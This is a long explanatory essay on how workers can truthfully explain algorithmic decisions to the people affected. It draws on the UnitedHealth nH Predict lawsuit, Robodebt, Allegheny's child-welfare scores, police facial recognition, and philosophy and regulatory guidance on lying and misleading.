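Someone who has spotted a mistake still has to appeal, and most people don't. Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance through which many older Americans receive their public health cover, often require approval before they will pay for treatment. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that in 2023 the insurers made nearly 50 million such decisions and refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12 percent of the refusals, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded.

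Potter writes a newsletter that is critical of insurers, and his figures come from the health research organisation KFF. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved, so they show how appeals work in this system but don't measure how often AI is wrong.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, as with Idaho's care budgets, so we can't apply the 80 percent to everyone and conclude that insurers wrongly refused more than two million requests. An appeal may also succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, in which case the original refusal may have been reasonable given the information available.

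Still, so many refusals went unappealed that even a low success rate among them would matter. Twelve percent of 3.2 million is about 384,000 appeals, of which about 307,000 succeeded. Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million or so refusals. If 11 percent of those would have been reversed on appeal, then about as many reversible refusals were left in place as appeals overturned.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

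The best-known dispute about AI and insurance refusals is a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which estimates from what happened to similar patients how long someone will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth let the program decide when to stop paying.

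InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* quotes the suit's allegation that UnitedHealth knew its algorithm had "a 90% error rate", a figure that has been widely repeated. Potter explains that the plaintiffs took this from the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and that they also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, patients appealed 2 refusals in every 1,000 and won about 90% of those appeals. We can't tell from this how many of the other 998 refusals were mistakes. The plaintiffs' argument about incentives is stronger than the error rate, because a company that knows almost nobody will appeal has little reason to avoid wrong refusals.

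UnitedHealth denies the allegations. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses, therapists and similar professionals who deal with patients and their families, may approve care but may not refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still needs the care, she passes the case to one of about 122 doctors, who decides without relying on nH Predict. UnitedHealth says the coordinators use the program to plan for the patient's return home and to help set the dates for reviewing whether the care is still necessary.

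So even on UnitedHealth's account, nH Predict may affect when a coordinator reviews a patient's case, and therefore when a doctor can refuse further care. If the company is right, a coordinator who told a family "a doctor made this decision" would be telling the truth but leaving out the program's possible effect on the timing. Potter, citing the health news site STAT, also writes that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1 percent of the program's estimate and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is correct, the coordinators may have had less freedom than the company's description suggests.

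The court has not decided who is right. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but it let the claims based on the insurance contract proceed. The main question now is whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove only that the company did not decide in the way it had promised, not that Lokken needed more care.

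The plaintiffs could not have pursued their case far with only the information that patients receive. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company wanted from it, and whether the company had designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The magistrate judge also ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of how it evaluated and paid care coordinators. She did not require it to disclose the program's source code, data or rules, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a dispute about the contract. This fits the difference between the kinds of challenge, since the plaintiffs are disputing who decided, not how the program calculated.

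According to UnitedHealth, patients receive a notice when their coverage in a nursing facility is about to end, but only those who appeal receive a separate, detailed explanation. A family must therefore decide whether to appeal before seeing the detailed reasons, which may be part of why so few do. The plaintiffs argue that the contract entitled them to a written statement that accurately listed every basis for a refusal. UnitedHealth replies that they have not pointed to a specific clause. Its plan documents do, however, promise a written statement explaining why it said no.

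The case was still some way from trial in September 2026. On 1 September, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a defence to its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The defence concerns whether the plaintiffs can claim that they paid too much for their insurance. They had opposed it in Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al.'s *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). On 4 September, in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. Until it does, the lawsuit covers only the named patients.

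The same document confirms that Lokken's side appealed and that UnitedHealth did not cover the care that followed. The high success rates are averages, so an individual appeal can still fail.

### Gathering evidence against the wrong ground

Suppose the applicant with the false debt collection account asks a bank adviser why he was refused. The adviser sees only a refusal on her screen and tells him that his income was too low. He may well believe her and go home. If he contests the refusal, he will collect payslips and a letter from his employer, and the bank may agree that his income is adequate. But the false account is still in the data, so the program refuses him again. Other lenders that use the same data may refuse him too.

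If he had known the real reason, he would have needed to ask the credit agency to correct one entry. Because he was given an invented one, he went to the wrong organisation with the wrong documents, and he may have used up the time allowed for an appeal. He may also have lost the will to try again, since he believes he answered the bank's objection and was refused anyway.

How much harm this does depends on how the appeal works. A reviewer who examines the whole application afresh may find the false account without the applicant's help, but one who looks only at the stated reason, or reads a file containing the same false entry, probably won't. Neither the FCA's participants nor Yurrita's interviewees went through a real appeal, so their answers cannot show how often reviewers catch or miss such errors. A trial that sent refused customers different letters and counted both appeals and reversals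 would be much better evidence.

An invented reason can occasionally help someone if it is obviously false. Kémy Adé's refusal letter listed work she had never done, and the Canadian immigration department reopened her file after her lawyer objected. But after someone disproves an invented reason, the office can reconsider, drop the false statement and refuse them again for the actual reason. They can't respond to that reason until then.

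The adviser would have done better to tell the applicant that she did not know why the program had refused him. He would have found that less satisfying than a story about his income, but it would have given him a reason to ask for the data the bank had used, where he could have seen the false account.

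## Who is answerable for what the worker says

Employers determine much of what their staff can honestly tell people, because they choose what the system records, what staff can see, which scripts they follow and which subjects they must avoid. For example, an adviser who doesn't know why a program refused a loan can say so only if her employer lets her. Outsiders rarely learn how an organisation makes these choices. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an exception because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses.

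### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services operated it through Centrelink, its benefits service. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview by Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the inquiry, which explains how the scheme worked. The program only did arithmetic and used no machine learning.

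Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but employers often gave the tax office only an annual total. The program spread that total evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a claimant had declared, the program treated her as having hidden the difference.

Suppose a woman has no work from July to December, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. In January she starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, and by the end of the tax year in June she has earned $26,000. The program divides this by 26 and records her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she was out of work. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150. She then appears to have been overpaid by $425 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in all. With a 10 percent penalty, she is asked to repay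 $6,077.50, although she owes nothing.

The department wrote to claimants before raising a debt. If they did not reply, the program used the average. If the woman replied and correctly confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year, the program could still use the average, and nobody had warned her of this.

Officials had averaged incomes before, but rarely, and usually with the claimant's agreement. They used to review about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacting the claimant and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Claimants now had to disprove the average themselves, sometimes with five-year-old payslips, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

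### What staff knew and what they could say

An officer could have explained one of these debts in a sentence: "We took your earnings for the year and assumed you earned the same amount every fortnight." Anyone with irregular work would have seen the mistake. But the debt notices gave no explanation, and the department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. It also told compliance officers to send people online. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

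The department had reason to know that the debts were unreliable. In 2014, its own analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Also in 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts based on averages might not be consistent with it.

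Frontline staff could see the errors in the files. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns in early 2016 with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with her directors. In January 2017 another Centrelink worker spoke anonymously to a journalist. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes a summary of that worker's allegations. One was that officers could not check the program's results against evidence that claimants or employers had already supplied. If so, an officer might have had payslips that disproved a debt but been unable to use them. She could have truthfully said "I have nothing that shows the debt is wrong", but only because the department had stopped her from looking.

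Other workers could not get their own records acted on. The Australian Senate's *Accountability and justice* (2022), as quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2022), describes a woman with a brain injury whose file recorded that debt recovery should pause during a review. Debt collectors kept phoning her. When her advocate asked why, someone first said it was probably a scam call and should be ignored. That person may have believed it, since the file showed that no one should have been calling.

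### One false sentence

On 25 January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, emailed staff about misrepresentations in the media. She assured them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated and recovered debts. Holmes found that this was false.

The claim was nearly two years old by then. After the Social Services lawyers objected to averaging in 2014, officials kept the plan but removed the word "averaging" from the Cabinet proposal. The version ministers approved in March 2015 said there would be no change to how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments. In 2017 the head of Social Services told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, much the same thing.

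The claim was partly true, because the department had occasionally averaged incomes in the past, and this may have made it easier to believe. A call-centre worker who repeated it to a claimant would have told her something untrue without lying. In April 2017, after officials had withheld and misdescribed legal advice, the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law, so a worker who looked for confirmation would have found it. The people who composed the claim, approved it or declined to correct it were responsible for the worker's false statement.

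### What happened to the objectors and the officials

Taylor emailed Campbell on the same day as the message to staff. Holmes found that Campbell did not engage with what Taylor or the anonymous worker had said. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor retired in mid-2017, after the government ignored her warnings that it was "stealing" from vulnerable people. She was right, and she later received a national honour, which the Department of Social Services announced in *Robodebt hero awarded King's Birthday honour*.

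The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated comments on the anonymous worker's allegations in less than 15 minutes, and none of his comments dealt with wrong debts. The department told the media that the claims were incorrect but later introduced a manual check, which Holmes took as tacit confirmation of some staff concerns. Many employees who wrote to the inquiry years later still would not give their names because they feared repercussions, according to Riotact (2023). InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) reports that a government taskforce on misconduct found that colleagues often took criticism of the scheme as an attempt to delay government policy.

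Some claimants appealed and won. A tribunal set aside several debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases and kept averaging in the others. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at this level, so neither an officer nor the next claimant could easily have found them. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that averages could not establish a debt without evidence of a steady income. The government then had to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of $1.751 billion. The mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide gave evidence to Holmes. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

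Consequences for officials' careers came much more slowly. The misconduct taskforce received 16 referrals. Former department heads argued that the law did not clearly allow it to investigate them, so Parliament amended the law in August 2024, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. The taskforce found that 12 people had broken the public service code. It named Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, but not the other ten, SBS reports.

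In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people whom Holmes had referred. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials during work on the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet. The Commission referred no one for prosecution, partly because courts could not hear key admissions made during its investigation.

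Both corruption findings concern what officials told other officials. Misleading an oversight body is serious and kept the scheme going, but the law made it much easier to hold someone responsible for that than for falsely reassuring claimants for two years.

### Scores that families do not see

Robodebt's managers had something discreditable to hide, but other institutions keep their staff quiet for reasons that deserve more sympathy. Since 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a program that scores reports of child neglect from 1 to 20, much like the one in Douglas County. The worker who takes the call sees the score. If it is high enough, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the county did not let families or their lawyers see the scores. In 2023 it described the case of Lauren and Andrew Hackney, parents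 with disabilities whose baby daughter the county had placed in foster care. They wanted to know whether the program had counted their disabilities against them, but could not find out.

The county's main justification for withholding the score is that it is only for deciding whether to investigate and could prejudice anyone who deals with the family later. This is a good reason to hide it from the investigator, because someone who knows that a family scored 19 might see neglect in an untidy kitchen. Hiding it also means an investigator who says "I don't know what your score was" is telling the truth. But the county's justification doesn't explain why the parents can't see the score once the investigation is over, when it can no longer prejudice the investigator.

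Agencies that keep scores secret often argue that people would otherwise game them. Allegheny's program relies mainly on records that public bodies already hold, such as earlier reports to child services, time in jail and use of public mental health care, and a parent can't change these. She could avoid future treatment to keep it off her record, which would be harmful, but she can already do that because the county has published the kinds of data it uses.

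Confidentiality is a stronger argument against full disclosure. A household's score may reflect a grandmother's psychiatric treatment or a former partner's conviction, and a parent has no automatic right to learn about either. The county also needs to protect the identity of the person who reported the family. It could deal with both problems by telling each adult the score and only the items that came from that adult's own records. This would take staff time and give the parent an incomplete explanation, but a worker could truthfully tell her that it was incomplete and why.

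### Police reports that left out the software

Allegheny keeps its investigators uninformed, but some American police officers know that software led them to a suspect and leave it out of their reports. In October 2024 the Washington Post published an investigation of records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 cases in which officers had used facial recognition. The software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns similar faces. Officers routinely did not tell defendants they had used it. Some wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", which was true but hid the software. Others falsely credited a witness or an officer with the first identification. The police in Coral Springs, Florida, told officers not to mention the software in written reports. A senior officer there said that state law exempted investigative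 techniques from public disclosure and that the department would reveal the source of a lead if asked in a criminal case.

A defendant can only ask if she suspects that software was involved, and a report that credits a witness gives her no reason to.

Police also argue that a match is a lead and not evidence, but a lead can shape the evidence that follows. The program picks out people who resemble the culprit, so a witness who sees one of them in a line-up may well choose that person, guilty or not. In Detroit, a program matched a still from a shop's security video to Robert Williams's driving licence. A security contractor who had seen only the video, not the theft, then picked his photograph out of a set. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 for a crime he had not committed. He learned about the software because a detective saw that he did not look like the man in the picture and remarked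 that the computer must have got it wrong.

Trade secrets are a weak reason for this kind of silence, because an officer can say that she used a program without revealing how it works. A court may even order disclosure of those details. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant, Francisco Arteaga, information about the program that had led police to him, including its error rates and any changes police had made to the picture.

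The rules now differ by state. Washington and Colorado require public bodies to tell a defendant before trial that they used facial recognition on him, and Maryland's 2024 law requires disclosure too. Under a settlement with Williams, Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. In states without a disclosure law, defendants often depend on the constitutional rule that prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defence, and prosecutors may not think a match qualifies. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so even required disclosure before trial may come too late to help a defendant. A line in the arrest report would reach him sooner and take the officer a few seconds to write.

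### The moral crumple zone

The detective blamed the computer. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. She called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that blaming the person protects the system and those who built it.

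One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Many accounts blamed the operators, though they had acted on what the panel showed them. Her idea also closely fits a later case, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driving seat, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had apparently been watching her phone, so she was not blameless, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

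Robodebt fits this pattern less neatly. Formal blame eventually fell on senior officials rather than call-centre staff, but frontline staff faced the anger and distress while the scheme was running. One told the inquiry that they had heard suicide attempts over the phone and were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, though Holmes cautioned that the staff who gave evidence might not be typical. For four years, claimants took the blame for the program's mistakes, because they had to prove their innocence and pay a penalty if they couldn't.

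Workers can also bear the consequences of an algorithm's use even when nobody blames them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes two years of fieldwork at an agency where caseworkers did "repair work" on top of their normal duties to fix disruption that algorithms had caused.

Experiments suggest that blame can shift toward the person or the machine. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When both made a mistake, people blamed the human more, as Elish would expect. Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung (2020) had people chat in a messaging app, some with AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, people held the AI partly responsible and their human partner less so. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2022) found that discrimination in hiring caused less outrage when an algorithm was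 responsible, and that people were less likely to hold the company legally liable.

None of these experiments tested a bank adviser or a caseworker who has to announce a refusal. Hohenstein and Jung's result gives some reason to think that saying "the computer decided" would shift blame away from the worker. Bigman's result suggests that it might also shift blame away from the employer, which is worse for the customer because the employer chose the program and can change it. If the adviser adds that the bank sets the rules the program applies, the customer at least knows whom to blame.

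### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to record what the system showed and what the worker did with it. The program can save its output, its version number and the time automatically, so the worker only has to add a line about what she relied on and what she told the person. If that takes two minutes and she sees 30 people a day, it would take her an hour a day, so an office would probably reserve it for refusals and other serious decisions. California has required a version of this from police since January 2026. When AI helped write a report, officers must say so on it, and their departments must keep the first draft.

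Records can also create a crumple zone. If the log shows only that a worker overrode the program and a child was later hurt, managers can easily blame her, while a worker who followed a bad score goes unnoticed. A fair record would include decisions to follow the program as well as decisions to override it, and the instructions managers gave. In 2014 officials from the two Australian departments discussed averaging at meetings where nobody took minutes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the public service set standards for documenting important decisions and discussions.

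Giving workers the power to pause or override a decision costs more. If Centrelink officers had spent half an hour checking each of 20,000 letters a week, it would have taken 10,000 hours a week, or about 270 full-time staff. The scheme's designers wanted to avoid this expense, but the online system failed and the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to answer questions. The inquiry estimated that the scheme saved $406 million and cost $971 million. Overrides can also be unfair, since two officers may treat the same case differently and some will favour the people they like. An office can limit this by letting any officer pause a decision but requiring a second person to reverse it.

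A worker who can't answer a question needs someone to pass it to. Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, now has instructions for calls about Robodebt on its page *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. If a caller asks whether an old debt belonged to the scheme, staff must transfer them to the compliance team, whose number is on the page. The original letters withheld this help. For other questions, the script has staff say that the inquiry was independent and that the government accepted its recommendations, fully or in principle. It leaves out that the debts were unlawful, so a caller who didn't already know this would have to find it in the report.

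Protections for workers who speak candidly are harder to design. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect workers who report wrongdoing to managers or watchdogs, not those who tell a claimant at the counter that her debt looks wrong. Employers have some reason for caution, because staff can be mistaken about the law and a department can't have each officer announcing her own view of it. Holmes recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programs and a process for managers to review and respond to staff feedback. The Australian government accepted or accepted in principle all of her recommendations. But a response is worth little if it comes from the person who caused the problem, as Taylor found when she wrote to Campbell. It would help more if an independent lawyer had to answer in writing within a fixed time. If the department allowed it, the officer could meanwhile tell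 the claimant that staff had questioned the method and the department was looking into it.

As a remedy, Caputo proposes that each American agency keep a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system it uses in its decisions, stating the system's purpose, how the agency has tested and monitored it, and which version was in use. The agency would have to follow a new legal procedure for any change to the system that amounts to changing the rule it applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Caputo argues that this would be cheaper than it sounds, because one evaluation can cover thousands of decisions.

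Robodebt is a useful test of the idea, though Caputo wrote about the United States. An honest dossier would have contained the 2014 finding that 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the manual result, which Taylor could have pointed to. Moving from occasional to automatic averaging would presumably have counted as a change to the rule. But the officials who deleted averaging from a Cabinet paper could have left it out of a dossier too. Deference to audits looks riskier still. The Ombudsman's 2017 report was in effect an audit, and officials had misled him, yet ministers quoted the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. Auditors would need their own access to the files and to frontline staff, and courts would have to be willing to question the audit's findings.

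A dossier also describes the system, not the individual case. A caseworker could learn from it that the program had used averages since a certain date, and how often they were wrong. She would still need the claimant's own file to know whether an average had produced this debt.

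## What a worker can truthfully say

Even when an office keeps good records, someone still has to explain them to the person it has refused. Philosophers who write about honesty distinguish several ways of doing this badly, and an adviser could do all of them by saying "A colleague has looked at your application."

### Lying, misleading and not caring

Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) defines a lie as a statement meant to deceive. The adviser lies if she knows that nobody has looked at the refusal and wants the customer to believe that somebody has. If she believes her manager, who told her that a colleague looks at every refusal, the sentence is still false, but she has not lied.

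Bok suggested that anyone who thinks a lie is justified should ask whether reasonable people, including those lied to, would accept the justification if they heard it openly. The German loan advisers who made up reasons for refusing loans so that they would look knowledgeable would struggle with this test, since a bank is unlikely to tell customers openly that its staff may do this.

Misleading differs from lying because every word can be true. Suppose a colleague did open the file, but only to check that the payslips had uploaded, after the program had already refused the loan. The adviser's sentence is then accurate, but the customer will still believe something false. The philosopher Jennifer Saul uses a well-known example in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*. Bill Clinton said of Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship," which was not a lie if he meant the present tense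 and the affair was over.

Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is no better than lying, other things being equal, except in special contexts, though many people think it is less bad. Webber (2023) summarises her argument as being that the two need not differ in what the speaker intends, in what results, or even much in the means. Webber had argued in 2013 that lying is worse because it does more damage to the speaker's credibility. Someone who catches a liar can no longer trust what she states or implies, whereas someone who catches a misleading speaker can still trust her literal words.

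Webber's point is weaker at a service counter. A barrister can rely on literal words because he can ask "Who looked, and when?", but a customer who has been refused rarely knows that he needs to ask. An adviser who chooses a true sentence because it will give him a false belief harms him about as much as a liar would. Workers also mislead people by accident, probably far more often, so it helps to know what a sentence is likely to suggest before saying it.

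Harry Frankfurt described another kind of speaker in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, one who does not care whether what he says is true. The adviser fits this description if she tells customers that someone looked at their case because they find it reassuring, with no idea whether anyone did, even if she happens to be right. Frankfurt thought this attitude was a greater threat to truth than lying, because a liar has to keep track of the facts. He also thought it was unavoidable when circumstances require people to talk about things they know nothing about, which is roughly the position of an adviser announcing an unexplained refusal.

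Even if a statement is true, a worker may not be justified in making it. The customer assumes she knows it is true, so she needs to have seen evidence for it.

### Ten sentences

The table applies this to things that workers plausibly say. It assumes that the worker is sincere.

| Sentence | True if | What she must have seen | What it may wrongly suggest | Better wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The computer decided." | The program's output settled the matter and staff had to follow it | The instructions she works under | That nobody chose the rules, or that nothing can be done | "A program applied the bank's criteria and refused. I can't change that, but the credit department can." |
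| "I decided; a score was one thing I looked at." | She could have decided otherwise and weighed other things too | Her notes, and when she opened the score | That the score counted for little | "I saw the score first, then read your file and decided." |
| "The software only makes a recommendation." | Staff consider each case and sometimes depart from it | How often they depart from it | That departing from it is easy | "It recommends, and we follow it about nine times out of ten." |
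| "Your income was too low." | The lender applied an income limit, or income was a main ground | The limit and his figure, or the lender's reasons | That a higher income will be enough next time | "The minimum is £25,000, and your form says £22,000." |
| "The system listed these factors, and I cannot confirm they were decisive." | The list belongs to this application | The list | That the list is complete, or that it is probably wrong | "The bank gives these as its main reasons. I can't tell whether changing one would be enough." |
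| "The program is right 95 percent of the time." | Someone tested it on similar cases | The test results | That it is 95 percent likely to be right about him | "Most of the people it flags turn out to owe nothing." |
| "The same rules apply to everyone." | The program treats identical entries identically, without exceptions | The procedure | That the rules refuse no group more than another | "Every form goes through the same program. I don't know whether it refuses some groups more often." |
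| "I can't tell you that." | She doesn't know, or she may not say | Her instructions | That she doesn't know when she does, or the reverse | "I know, but I'm not allowed to say," or "Nobody has told me." |
| "I do not know why." | She doesn't know | Everything the screen and the file would show her | That nobody knows | "I don't know why. The credit department can find out, and I'll send them your question today." |
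| "A person has reviewed this." | Someone able to change the result considered the case | A record of who did so, and when | That the review came before the decision, or was thorough | "Ms Khan in the credit department read your file on Tuesday and kept the refusal." |

"A person has reviewed this" may be the hardest of these statements to make truthfully, though it looks like the simplest. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator until September 2026, distinguished two kinds of review in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). "Human involvement" takes place while the organisation is deciding, and "human intervention" takes place afterwards, when the person asks for it. A customer who is told only that a person has reviewed the decision cannot tell which kind took place, so he may think he has already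 had the review he is entitled to ask for.

According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, a law firm's summary of the draft, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change a decision and must look at every case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks don't count. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, also from a law firm, reports that the ICO looked at recruitment in 2026 and found that many organisations claiming human review carried it out superficially or inconsistently. A recruiter in one of them could tell a candidate in good faith that a person had reviewed his application and be wrong. If all she has seen is a box marked "reviewed", she can say that somebody ticked it.

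The sentence about accuracy misleads because the figure doesn't tell a flagged person how likely the flag is to be right. Suppose a benefits office uses a program to flag people it has overpaid. In tests, the program flagged 95 percent of those who had been overpaid and passed 95 percent of the others. If the office has overpaid 2 percent of its claimants, then out of 1,000 claimants the program flags 19 of the 20 who owe money and 49 of the 980 who don't. Only 19 of the 68 people it flags, or 28 percent, owe anything. A worker who quotes the 95 percent to one of them is accurate, but suggests that he almost certainly owes money when he probably doesn't. ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, which is about recruitment, includes the tool's accuracy among the things employers should tell candidates. This is good advice only if the figure is relevant to what the person wants to know.

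A worker who says "I decided; a score was one thing I looked at" may not know how much the score influenced her, so it is better to give only the order of events.

An adviser who never scrolls down to the reasons on her screen can truthfully say "I do not know why." The answer becomes honest once she has looked at the information available to her, and useful if she adds what she does know and who knows the rest.

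### Three conversations

In these invented conversations, one for each position AI can take, the person asks the five questions in order: whether AI was involved, what data it used, what it produced and how much that counted, why it produced that, and whether the rule is fair.

A man asked his council for 14 hours of home care a week, and it has offered him ten. The caseworker's notes show that she visited him, wrote down ten hours, and opened the program's estimate the next day. He asks whether a computer decided. "No, I did," she says, "but a program also made an estimate." She turns the screen to show him the form it used, which they filled in together in March. "It estimated nine hours. I had already written down ten, and I kept to that." He asks why it estimated nine. "I don't know. The supplier warns us that it can go too low for people just out of hospital, but that isn't you. I chose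 ten because you can wash and dress yourself, but you need help with meals and the stairs." He asks whether that is fair. "The council only pays for help that nobody at home can give. Councillors set that rule to make the money go further, and I can't change it. If the form is wrong, or things have got worse since March, you can tell me and I'll assess you again. If you think I've misjudged it, the letter explains how to appeal. The council must receive your appeal by 14 January."

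The caseworker can mention the problem with hospital patients only because the supplier told her about it. A radiologist whom Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted his software to give him similar warnings when something about a scan might limit the software's performance, or when the patient's data did not match the data it had learned from.

**Arbiter.** A bank adviser in Britain sees a refusal on her screen, with one reason underneath. The customer asks whether a computer turned him down. "Yes. A program compared your application with the bank's criteria. Nobody has reviewed the result, and nobody at this branch can change it." She reads out what the program used: the income and rent she typed in, his account history, and a credit bureau's report, which shows a debt collection account from last spring. He says he has never had a debt collector after him. "The debt collection account is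 listed as the main reason. I can't see whether you'd have passed without it." He asks whether one old debt should count for so much. "The credit department set that rule because people with a recent debt in collection miss more payments. I don't know how well it works for someone on your income. But if the debt isn't yours, the first step is to ask the bureau to correct the report. Here is the address. I'll record today that you dispute the debt, and you can ask the bank to have a person look at the refusal. It has to answer within a month, or tell you by then why it needs longer."

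The adviser reads out the data first, so the customer would have found the false entry even if the adviser's screen had shown no reason and she had answered "I don't know" to the fourth question.

A recruiter phones a woman whose application she has rejected, and the woman asks whether software rejected her. The recruiter says, "Our software ranked everyone who applied, and you came 31st out of 140. It used your CV and your answers to five questions on the form, but not your covering letter. I formally made the decision, but we interview the top ten unless a recruiter persuades the team to interview someone lower down. I didn't read your CV before I rejected you." The woman asks why she came 31st. "I don't know. The supplier gave us a list of what the software looks for, and I can send you that, but it doesn't show what counted in your case." She asks whether the ranking is fair to older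 applicants. "I've seen a test comparing men and women, but I don't know of one for age. The head of recruitment chose the software, so I'll send you her address and you can ask her. If the software misread your CV, you can tell me by Friday what it got wrong, and I'll read the application myself and put it to the team."

This recruiter says things most employers would rather she didn't. But the applicant now knows that no person has read her application yet and that someone still could, which "we considered your application carefully" would have hidden.

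Some questions can't be answered in one conversation, however well the explanation is worded. A restaurant worker told Lee and colleagues that the scheduling software always seemed to put the same coworker at the bar, and wondered if it was really because that coworker was faster. An explanation of one day's rota would not answer her question. She would need to see how the software had assigned people over several months.

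### Official guidance and professional codes

The most detailed British advice on conversations like these is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO, the data protection regulator, wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO put the guidance under review after Parliament changed data protection law in 2025. The ICO's successor, the Information Commission, plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the code as forthcoming in mid-November. For now, organisations have the older guidance and the March 2026 draft, which covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

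ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation: the rationale, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the impact on the person. Together they cover nearly everything in the five questions. None is specifically about how much the AI's output counted, but when a person has really taken part in a decision, the organisation must make clear how and why that person reached a judgement with the AI's help.

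ICO's *Task 6* has advice on delivery that suits a counter well. It recommends giving the most relevant explanation first and making the rest easy to get, so as not to overload people. It treats the explanation as the start of a conversation with a competent person, and recommends explaining the process before there is a decision. In its example of software that helps detect cancer, patients learn beforehand who is responsible for the diagnosis and which of their data the system will use. A nurse who explains this before the scan answers the first two questions before the patient has any bad news to absorb.

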